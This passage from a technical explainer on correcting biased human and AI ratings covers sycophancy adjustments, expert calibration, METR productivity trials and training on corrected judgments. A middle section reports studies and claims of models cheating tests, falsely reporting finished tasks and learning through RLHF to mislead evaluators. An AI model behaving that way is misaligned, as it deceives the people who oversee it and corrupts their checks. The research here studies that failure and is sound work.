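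The annotators discussed earlier have a taste that adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer. This example assumes that the agreeing answer deserves to lead by 0.5 when the user is right and trail by 0.5 when the user is wrong, and that users are right 80% of the time. The table shows the agreeing answer's lead under different corrections.

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
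| Deserved lead | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lead the reward model learns | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| After subtracting agreement's average effect | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| After subtracting its effect with correctness held fixed | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| After Shapira and colleagues' penalty | +1.3 | 0 |

A single term for agreement would be about 1.1 instead of 0.8, because users are mostly right and the term would include some credit for deserved agreement. Subtracting it would remove over half of the lead that an agreeing answer deserves when the user is right. Adding a term for correctness fixes this, and Sharma and colleagues' regression included one for truthfulness. But someone then has to judge which answers are correct, and the method assumes that annotators like agreement equally whether or not it is deserved. Judging by the Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment figures, that assumption often fails.

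The penalty avoids harming deserved agreement but leaves it over-rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that data with many valid claims may teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded. They suggest checking the mix of valid and invalid claims and reweighting it before training. In the example, giving both kinds equal weight would lower the single term to about 0.75, close to the true 0.8.

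Moving towards a user who turns out to be wrong can be reasonable, because the user's belief is evidence. Suppose a model assigns answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions says B. The odds of A fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.64, so the model should now favor B.

*BASIL* (2025) therefore measures both how far a model's judgment shifts and whether the shift brings it closer to what probability theory prescribes. It also compares the shifts when a belief is attributed to the user and when it is attributed to a third party. A larger shift for the user is harder to justify unless there is reason to think the user knows more. Annotators must also decide whether a model that changed its answer had good reason to, and a developer who modeled each annotator's beliefs might be able to separate reasonable deference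 from flattery.

There is some evidence that a simple correction for length removes credit for real quality. Longer answers tended to win in Chatbot Arena, but when GPT-4o was asked only to lengthen answers, people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the longer version just 33.7% of the time. The people and questions differed, but the contrast suggests that Arena voters were partly rewarding the content of the extra words. LMSYS acknowledges this possibility, giving the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

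If annotators dislike padding, subtracting the whole effect of length from a reward model would penalize answers for being thorough. A developer could instead estimate the effect of length from controlled pairs, which have the same content at different lengths, and subtract only that effect.

Correcting for structure and tone also requires deciding what counts as quality. When only one of two answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' training data had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, perhaps because lists are easier to read. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Researchers can measure such preferences with controlled pairs, but someone still has to decide which ones a model should satisfy.

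## Correcting experts who are too confident

An expert who reviews an AI-written proof may give both a verdict, such as that the proof is wrong, and their confidence in it, such as 90%. Developers can use this confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck and whom to believe when experts disagree, but only if verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

### Calibration and resolution

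Confidence calibration is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Resolution is how much the expert's accuracy differs between verdicts they are more and less sure of. In the table, four experts each give 100 verdicts and get 75 right.

| Expert | Stated confidence | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% on all 100 | Good | None | 0.188 |
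| B | 90% on all 100 | Overconfident | None | 0.210 |
| C | 99% on 50 (45 right), 69% on 50 (30 right) | Overconfident | Some | 0.173 |
| D | 90% on 50 (45 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | Good | Same as C | 0.165 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It equals

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + calibration error − resolution

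Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy at each level of confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy. For expert C, the sum is 0.1875 + 0.0081 − 0.0225, or about 0.173.

Expert C is overconfident but more useful than A, who is perfectly calibrated. If a developer rechecks the 50 verdicts that C is less sure of, it will find 20 of C's 25 mistakes. With A, the developer can only pick 50 verdicts at random, which would contain 12 or 13 mistakes on average.

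### Shrinking the log-odds

An expert who says 90% is claiming odds of 9 to 1. If they are right only 75% of the time when they say this, the true odds are 3 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is 2.20 and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the expert's log-odds are twice as large as they should be. Halving them is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated 99% means odds of 99 to 1, whose square root is about 9.95, so it becomes about 91%, and a stated 70% becomes about 60%. This correction turns expert C into expert D.

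The correction keeps the expert's judgments in the same order, because a higher stated confidence always leads to a higher corrected one. It also doesn't change any verdicts, since 50% stays at 50%. But if the developer wants to recheck every verdict with less than an 80% chance of being right, it should recheck every verdict this expert is less than 94% sure of. The correction can also change the order between experts, so this expert's 90% now ranks below a well-calibrated colleague's 80%.

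One pair of numbers is enough to set the factor only if the expert exaggerates equally at every level of confidence. A developer can check this with seeded items grouped by stated confidence, and should also check passes and fails separately, because a lenient expert may be overconfident only about passes.

Estimating the factor takes a lot of data. If an expert is right on 30 of 40 verdicts given with 90% confidence, the factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. With 300 right out of 400, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 0.6.

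Rescaling cannot help when confidence is unrelated to being right. Suppose an expert reports 99% confidence half the time and 70% the other half, and is right 75% of the time in both cases. Halving the log-odds gives 91% and 60%, both of which are wrong. The best correction replaces every number with 75%, which makes the calibration perfect but doesn't show which verdicts to recheck. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions had a similar problem, because they did much worse on the incorrect assertions but were no less confident about them.

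### How checking can add false confidence

Doing more research can make overconfidence worse. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 lay evaluators, who knew that GPT-4 was usually right, each judged 48 questions. They gave a probability for each question at the start, after seeing the model's answer, and after checking that answer online. Checking online made them more confident even in the wrong answers.

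The research helped on average. Among participants who got no further help, it multiplied the odds they assigned to the correct answer by about 2.2. Over the whole process, participants moved further towards right answers than wrong ones, by about a factor of 2 in the odds, so their confidence still distinguished somewhat between right and wrong answers.

It can be reasonable to grow more confident in an answer after researching it and finding nothing wrong. Suppose research turns up evidence against an answer 50% of the time if the answer is wrong and 10% of the time if it is right. Someone who starts out 75% confident should then rise to 84% if they find no such evidence and fall to 38% if they do. But their average log-odds across all the wrong answers should fall, by about 0.5 in this example, because the drop when they find evidence is larger than the rise when they don't, and each happens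 for half of the wrong answers. This average can't rise for anyone who correctly judges how much their research reveals. The participants' average rose, so they probably overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one.

The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues measured a similar shift in 192 people who questioned GPT-3.5. The log-odds that people assigned to the model's answer rose by 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began undecided would have ended about 82% confident in a right answer and 69% confident in a wrong one. The result for wrong answers is hard to interpret because the model sometimes gave the wrong answer when asked directly but then argued for the correct one during the conversation.

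Neither money nor guidance fixed the problem in the main experiment. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote a list of questions to research for about half the participants, who were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts later reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that the model had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

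Ten more people did the task without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, but their accuracy varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 for those who saw the AI's answers. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the contrast suggests that seeing the answer pulled both good and bad evaluators towards the model's own accuracy of 75%. If so, it removed useful information about which evaluators to trust. Recording each evaluator's verdict before they see the AI's would preserve that information.

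These results come from only 12 wrong answers, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker when answers are easier to evaluate.

### Cooke's classical model

Rescaling corrects each expert's numbers. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts with better records without changing their numbers. It has informed decisions about nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease.

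Experts estimate each quantity by giving three values, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. The analysts know, or will soon learn, the answers to some of the questions, called seed questions. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest value.

The model scores each expert on two things. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, let s be the share of the N true answers that fell in each range and p the share that should have. The analyst computes

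2N × the sum of s × log(s/p) over the four ranges

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. *Informativeness* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. The table gives an invented example with ten seed questions, where misses are equally often too high and too low.

| Expert | Answers outside the expert's 90% range | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
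|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 78% |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| C | 6 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 1% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because the correct answer fell outside them six times out of ten. Poor scores like this are common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts across 33 applications were statistically accurate.

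The model then mixes the experts' probability distributions in proportion to their weights, so the values each expert considers likely remain possible. Averaging the experts' values instead can create overconfidence. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging gives 5 to 6, a range that is just as narrow but that both experts consider very unlikely.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) ran the most extensive test in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analyzing 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for different splits. The weighted mixture had a higher combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

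That advantage came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. Average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The gain also depended on having one very good expert. When a single expert received all the weight, the combined score was about twice as high as with equal weights. Otherwise, it was 1.4 times as high.

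For single best guesses, asking experts about their uncertainty mattered more than how their answers were weighted. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as using the median of an equally weighted mixture of their distributions, and 1.65 times as large as using the median of a performance-weighted mixture. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced errors by only about 12%. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and measure the errors.

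Critics have long doubted that the advantage carries over to new questions. According to Cooke (2008), Robert Clemen believed that performance weights do no better than equal weights outside the questions used to set them. Cooke called this the most important issue Clemen raised, and acknowledged that with ten seed questions, removing just one often changes the weighted mixture's calibration score by a factor of 2 or 3. Early tests on held-out questions gave uneven results. The 2020 analysis is stronger evidence, but its lead author invented the method, and a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for each test.

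Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are due to luck. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel and recalculated the scores. If no expert were better than another, the shuffled panels' scores should have resembled the real ones. They differed, and chance was a very unlikely explanation (p-values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹²). This shows that experts differ in skill, but not that ten questions are enough to identify the best ones.

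People who grade AI outputs rarely give ranges for quantities, but a developer can apply the same idea to pass/fail verdicts with stated probabilities. The developer would score raters on seeded items and give more weight to those whose confidence matched their accuracy. But weighting, like averaging, can't remove an error that all the raters share.

### Weighting verdicts by stated confidence

A developer without a record for each rater could instead give more weight to the most confident raters. UK AISI suggests testing two versions, one that gives less weight to a rater's unsure choices and one that gives less weight to poorly calibrated raters.

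If raters are well calibrated and make independent mistakes, the best method is to add their log-odds. Suppose one rater is 95% sure that an output is good, two are 70% sure that it is bad, and good and bad outputs are equally common. The log-odds are 2.94 for good and a total of 1.69 for bad, so the output has a 78% chance of being good, although a majority vote would fail it.

Overconfidence can reverse this result. If the first rater's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, the corrected totals are 1.47 for good and 1.69 for bad, so the output should fail. If all three raters are equally overconfident, halving their log-odds doesn't change the verdict, but it lowers the chance that the output is good from 78% to 65%.

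Errors that raters share are more dangerous. Suppose an AI's answer cites an invented study. Two of five raters take the detailed citation as a sign of quality and are 90% sure that the answer is good. The other three find it slightly odd and are 65% sure that the answer is bad. A majority vote correctly fails the answer. Adding log-odds gives 4.39 for good and 1.86 for bad, which makes the combined probability that the answer is good 93%. This method counts the same misleading cue twice and gives it extra weight because the two raters found it convincing.

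Raters' confidence is a useful guide only if they are surer when right than when wrong on the kind of output being rated. This may be true of most outputs but not of those designed to sound authoritative, where raters miss more factual errors. A developer can test this by seeding fluent but wrong outputs and comparing the confidence of raters who pass them with that of raters who fail them. If those who pass them are surer, a plain vote is safer for such outputs.

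A person working with an AI system can also weight by confidence, answering when they feel sure and deferring to the AI when they don't. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this partly explains an influential 2022 result in which people helped by an AI beat both unaided people and the AI alone on a test of factual knowledge. When they reanalyzed 399 of the conversations, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), though harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. If the confidence explanation is right, the benefit will shrink as models come to know everything their evaluators know.

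### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experts can also be wrong in a consistent direction about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. A coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

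| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they could not. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, and outside experts did no better. Economists predicted time savings of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

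Because we know the size of the error, we could try to correct for it. The developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the true figure was 1.19, so the correction would multiply their estimates by about 1.5. This would have been reasonable for the same developers using the same tools, but the tools soon changed.

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025. For ten of the original developers, AI now reduced task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more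 than it did in early 2025, but cannot tell by how much.

Self-reports have become much more optimistic. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. The median reported increase in the *value* of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

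Nothing supports dividing the reported threefold speed-up by 1.5 to get a twofold one, because that correction comes from 16 developers in early 2025 and the threefold figure comes from different people with newer tools. Measuring the bias again would require a new comparison of work with and without AI, and developers are increasingly unwilling to take part in one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives everyone the same task, so developers cannot hold tasks back. In this pilot, people using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups used AI, the result cannot show how far people now overestimate its benefits.

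## Using corrected judgments to train a model

METR's trials with software developers showed how a correction can go out of date when tools change. Training a model on a rater's judgments makes a correction go out of date faster, because the model's outputs change in response to the rater's mistakes.

### Why the measured error rates stop holding

Suppose the rater in the running example passes 10% of obvious faults and 70% of subtle ones, as in the earlier example of seeded items, and that half of the 400 bad outputs have obvious faults and half have subtle ones. A developer then trains the model to earn passes. The model gets no better at the task, but it replaces half of its obvious faults with subtle ones.

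| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs passed | 570 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
| Outputs with obvious faults passed | 20 of 200 | 10 of 100 |
| Outputs with subtle faults passed | 140 of 200 | 210 of 300 |
| Pass rate | 73% | 79% |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Corrected rate, using the old specificity | 60% | 71% |
| True share of good outputs | 60% | 60% |

Specificity falls only because the mix of faults has changed. With the old specificity, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.79 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55, or 71%, which shows an 11-point improvement that did not happen. With the new specificity, the estimate would be 0.24/0.40, or 60%.

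Correcting the verdicts before training on them doesn't help. The formula, applied to single verdicts, gives each pass a value of 0.60/0.55 = 1.09 and each fail a value of −0.40/0.55 = −0.73. These values average 0.60 over the original 1,000 outputs, which is the correct average. But a wrong pass still gets the same value as a right one, so training favors the same outputs as before. It may even favor them more strongly, because the gap between a pass and a fail has grown from 1 to 1.82.

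How much harm this does depends on what the model can do. Fixing an obvious fault raises the chance of a pass from 10% to 95%, while hiding it raises the chance to 70%. A model that can fix the fault gets the most reward by fixing it, but one that can only hide it still gets most of that reward. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks near the limit of the model's ability, which people often find hard to check too.

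The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. Much of this research has no clear test of success, and human judgment of it is systematically flawed. After a system is trained for approval, its remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, so its research can pass extensive review and still be badly wrong. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

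The paper argues this rather than measuring it, but it cites misleading behavior in recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. The paper adds that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### An early experiment and its revision

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how people's error rates change when a model trains on human approval or a stand-in for it. They used two small models of the time. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

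For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

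| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Easier questions can't explain the rise in false acceptance rates, because those rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Lack of effort can't explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first one.

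Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported major problems in the code. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models were never given the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to write convincing answers.

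Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as it had in their rerun of the original setup.

They tested only one of the three cases and used no human evaluators, so they can't say how often people would have accepted the new model's wrong answers. The programming result may be more reliable, but the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

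Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that training software often shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read long articles.

The experiment is still good evidence that approval and false acceptance can rise together when the reward can't recognize correct answers, but weak evidence of how often this happens when the reward can. In Wen and colleagues' own comparison, a model trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the reward's ability to recognize correct answers matters. Their critics also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

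### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose correcting how feedback is interpreted instead of correcting its average. They cite a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of a ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A developer who knew about this mistaken belief could treat the feedback as approval of grasping and train the robot to grasp.

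The proposal treats each output as a set of features, such as being valid or containing a security vulnerability. The evaluator attaches a weight to each feature, and then

true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its weight)

score given = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its weight)

If the developer knows the believed amounts and the scores, it can solve the second equation for the weights and substitute them into the first.

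The table gives a simplified version of one of Lang and Forré's examples, with invented scores.

| Code | What it contains | What the reviewer believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid, simple | Valid, simple | 4 |
| B | Valid, vulnerability | Valid | 3 |
| C | Valid, vulnerability | Valid, vulnerability | −2 |

The reviewer believes that B is just valid code, so validity is worth 3. It then follows from A that simplicity is worth 1, and from C that a vulnerability is worth −5. The true value of B is therefore 3 − 5 = −2, although the reviewer gave it a 3. A developer who ignored the reviewer's beliefs would see two pieces of code with the same features, scored 3 and −2, and might value such code at the average of 0.5.

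Without C, the scores would contain no information about how much the reviewer minds vulnerabilities. A weight of +5 would fit the scores as well as −5, so the developer could end up rewarding vulnerabilities.

In general, the developer can recover the true values if every combination of features an output can have is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed they saw. The evaluator can therefore miss a kind of fault often, as long as they sometimes recognize it. If no reviewer ever notices a vulnerability, the developer can't learn its weight from their scores, however many there are. Prior knowledge about the weights can sometimes fill such a gap.

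Knowing exactly what evaluators believe is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré show that a richer model of beliefs will also do, provided that it can represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a capable language model:

1. Prompt one copy of the model to think like a typical human evaluator.
2. Find weights that predict people's scores from the internal activity of that copy.
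3. Apply the same weights to an unprompted copy, which may recognize faults that people miss.

They have not tested this, and they call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part. A prompt might change the model's answers without changing its internal activity in the same way. Seeded items could provide a check, since the prompted copy should miss the same faults as the raters. A less ambitious option is for reviewers to list the features they think they see before scoring.

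### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal the errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that, without further assumptions, no number of verdicts is enough for a developer to learn both what raters value and how they err. They treat behavior as the product of a person's values and a "planner", which turns those values into actions. Any values can explain any behavior, given a suitable planner.

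Suppose a rater passes fluent answers even when they are wrong. These explanations all predict the same verdicts:

| What the rater values | How the rater acts on it |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Misses errors in fluent text |
| Exactly the answers they pass | Flawlessly |
| Exactly the answers they fail | Always does the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing | Gives these verdicts regardless |

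More verdicts don't help, because each explanation will fit those too. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the last three explanations require little more than a list of the rater's verdicts, while the first requires an account of human values and human error. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. That length depends on the programming language, so they offer the result for "reasonable" languages rather than as a strict theorem about all languages.

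They conclude that someone has to supply an assumption about what counts as an error. A reference mark supplies one. Once the developer decides that a rater is trying to pass correct answers, a wrong answer that the rater passes is a mistake rather than a preference.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether such assumptions are enough. They simulated 12 kinds of agent, including shortsighted and overconfident ones, moving around a grid to collect rewards. They then used a neural network to infer the rewards from the agents' behavior, and measured how much of the available reward one could collect by relying on its estimates.

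| Assumption about the agents | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| They make no errors | 67% |
| They make only random errors | 80% |
| Unknown errors, but known rewards on some tasks | 90% |
| Unknown errors, but close to the best behavior | 86% |
| Unknown errors and neither kind of help | 3% |

Known rewards are the counterpart of reference marks, and they raised the share of the reward that the method recovered from almost nothing to 90%. But 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations came with known rewards, and the agents were simulations. Shah and colleagues were also cautious because the neural network planned imperfectly. For an agent that made no errors, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered 87% to 89%. Imperfect planning therefore lost about as much reward as learning the errors gained.

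Both successful versions also assume that an agent errs the same way on similar tasks. For raters, this means that their errors on outputs with reference marks must resemble their errors on other outputs, and training can break this assumption.

### When the model of human error is slightly wrong

Any model of raters' errors will be somewhat inaccurate. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that even a tiny inaccuracy can ruin the result in the worst case. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, a person could differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the developer to infer a reward far from the true one.

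The proof works by putting the person's bias on exactly the actions in the dataset, which would be a strange coincidence in ordinary data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error has a limit:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and c measures how sharply the choices identify one set of values. Roughly, the condition fails if making an option more valuable can lead people to choose it less often. Because the limit is on the squared error, halving the maximum possible error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

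Hong and colleagues also had ten people play a game that involves landing a spacecraft. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers' model of the players became more accurate, so did its estimate of where they were trying to land.

These results are encouraging for careful measurement, but less so for training. The guarantee holds on average over the situations people faced when they provided the data, and a trained model may produce very different outputs. Training also pushes the model toward outputs whose reward is too high, so it may come closer to the worst case than ordinary data collection would. Hong and colleagues point out that small errors in a reward can have large effects in some environments.

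Mistaking the type of error can be especially harmful. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that assuming purely random errors did much more damage than the differences between the types of error. In one example, a shortsighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A system that assumes random errors infers that the nearby reward must be almost as large. Similarly, a developer who treats missed vulnerabilities as random slips might conclude that reviewers hardly mind them.

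### Checking raters as the model changes

The most direct safeguard is to measure the raters' error rates again on outputs from each new version of the model. Reusing the old bad items would not reveal the problem. In the running example, half of those items have obvious faults, so the rater would still pass 40% of them after training.

Suppose the developer obtains reference marks for 500 random outputs from each version and mixes those outputs into the rater's normal work. About 200 from each version would be bad, which is enough to detect the rise in false acceptance from 0.40 to 0.55, a difference of about three standard errors. With only 100 bad outputs from each version, the difference would be about two standard errors. Even with up-to-date error rates, the corrected average is less precise than before, because the rater has become worse at separating good outputs from bad. With 1,000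 rated outputs and 100 reference items of each kind, the standard error rises from 0.05 to about 0.07.

Planted faults are a poor substitute here for faults that arise during training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was excellent at finding flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately sabotaged, but hardly better than guessing on code from a model trained on simple tests.

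The developer should also avoid using these reference marks to train the model or to choose which version to keep. If ten versions are all 60% good and the developer measures each on a separate sample of 200 outputs, the highest-scoring version will appear to be about 65% good on average, by luck. Measuring the chosen version on a new sample avoids this overestimate.

It also helps to write down a stopping rule before training starts. For each version, the developer can compare approval with reference accuracy on the same outputs. In the running example, the gap grows from 13 points to 19 while accuracy stays at 60%. The standard error of the change in the gap is about 2.8 points with 500 outputs per version and about 2.0 with 1,000. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed, because accuracy may also be rising, but more slowly than approval. A reasonable rule is to stop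 when the gap has clearly widened and accuracy has not clearly improved. The developer can then return to the last version before that point, teach raters about the faults they now miss, and collect new judgments before training again.

For work that nobody can check reliably, this rule has no reference accuracy to use. Spot checks by the developer's own staff may not help because, as Wen and colleagues warn, the outputs that mislead raters can also mislead the staff. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests testing oversight methods on substitute tasks. Non-experts could judge work that experts can check, or people could review an AI system's attempt at a research problem solved after the system's training cutoff. Success on such tasks would justify more trust in a method, but harder work may contain different kinds of faults.

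## Testing whether a correction kept the useful signal

A correction can remove leniency and still leave the scores less useful than before. A developer can check for this with reference items that played no part in estimating the correction:

1. Split the reference set at random into two parts, keeping outputs from the same task together so that near-copies don't end up on both sides.
2. Estimate the correction from the first part, for example how many points to subtract from each rater's scores.
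3. Apply it unchanged to the raters' scores for the second part.
4. Compare the scores with the reference marks before and after the correction.
5. Repeat with other random splits to see how much the result varies.

Step 4 needs three measures. Mean error, the average of score minus reference mark, measures leniency. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the reference marks, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Discrimination is the percentage of all possible pairs of one good and one bad output in which the good one scores higher. Guessing would give 50%.

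The test should pool outputs from several raters, because subtracting the same amount from all of one rater's scores can't change how that rater's outputs rank against each other. Such a test might have revealed the harm from reviewer normalization at ICML 2012 before anyone used the scores. A correction to an average pass rate doesn't change any individual verdict, so mean error is the only measure that applies to it.

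### Zero mean error and a worse ranking

Suppose a rater scores each of five outputs 2 points too high. The developer wrongly blames the rater's preference for long answers and deducts a point for every full 100 words.

| Output | Words | Reference mark | Rater's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 400 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
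| E | 400 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

If good outputs are those that deserve at least a 6, the measures change as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | +2 | 0 |
| Average size of error | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Good output scores above bad one | 6 of 6 pairs | 3 of 6 pairs |

Both measures of error improve, but the corrected scores separate good outputs from bad no better than guessing. Subtracting 2 from every score would have removed the error and kept the outputs in the same order.

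### A held-out test on essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested several corrections on AI judges that score Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The study estimated each correction from 100 essays with human marks and tested it on 400 others, repeating this for 200 random splits.

| Correction | Typical error on new essays (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the judge's average error | 160 |
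| Fit a straight line | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human marks | 178 |

The most flexible correction did worse than the two simple ones because it fitted chance features of the 100 essays. The difference between the two simple ones could be due to chance. Estimating the average error from only 10 essays brought the typical error down to 167 points, so further human marks added little.

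With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Subtracting its average error reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes to 16%, cutting total mistakes by more than half. The correction is worthwhile only if a wrong pass does less than about three times as much harm as a wrong fail.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an AI judge and a person scored 20 pairs of code samples, each made up of a raw version and an AI-improved one. Their rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.77), but the judge's average gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the person's. It isn't clear which of them was wrong. If the size of an improvement matters, the developer should also compare the gaps in the corrected scores with those in the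 reference marks.

### When the reference marks are noisy

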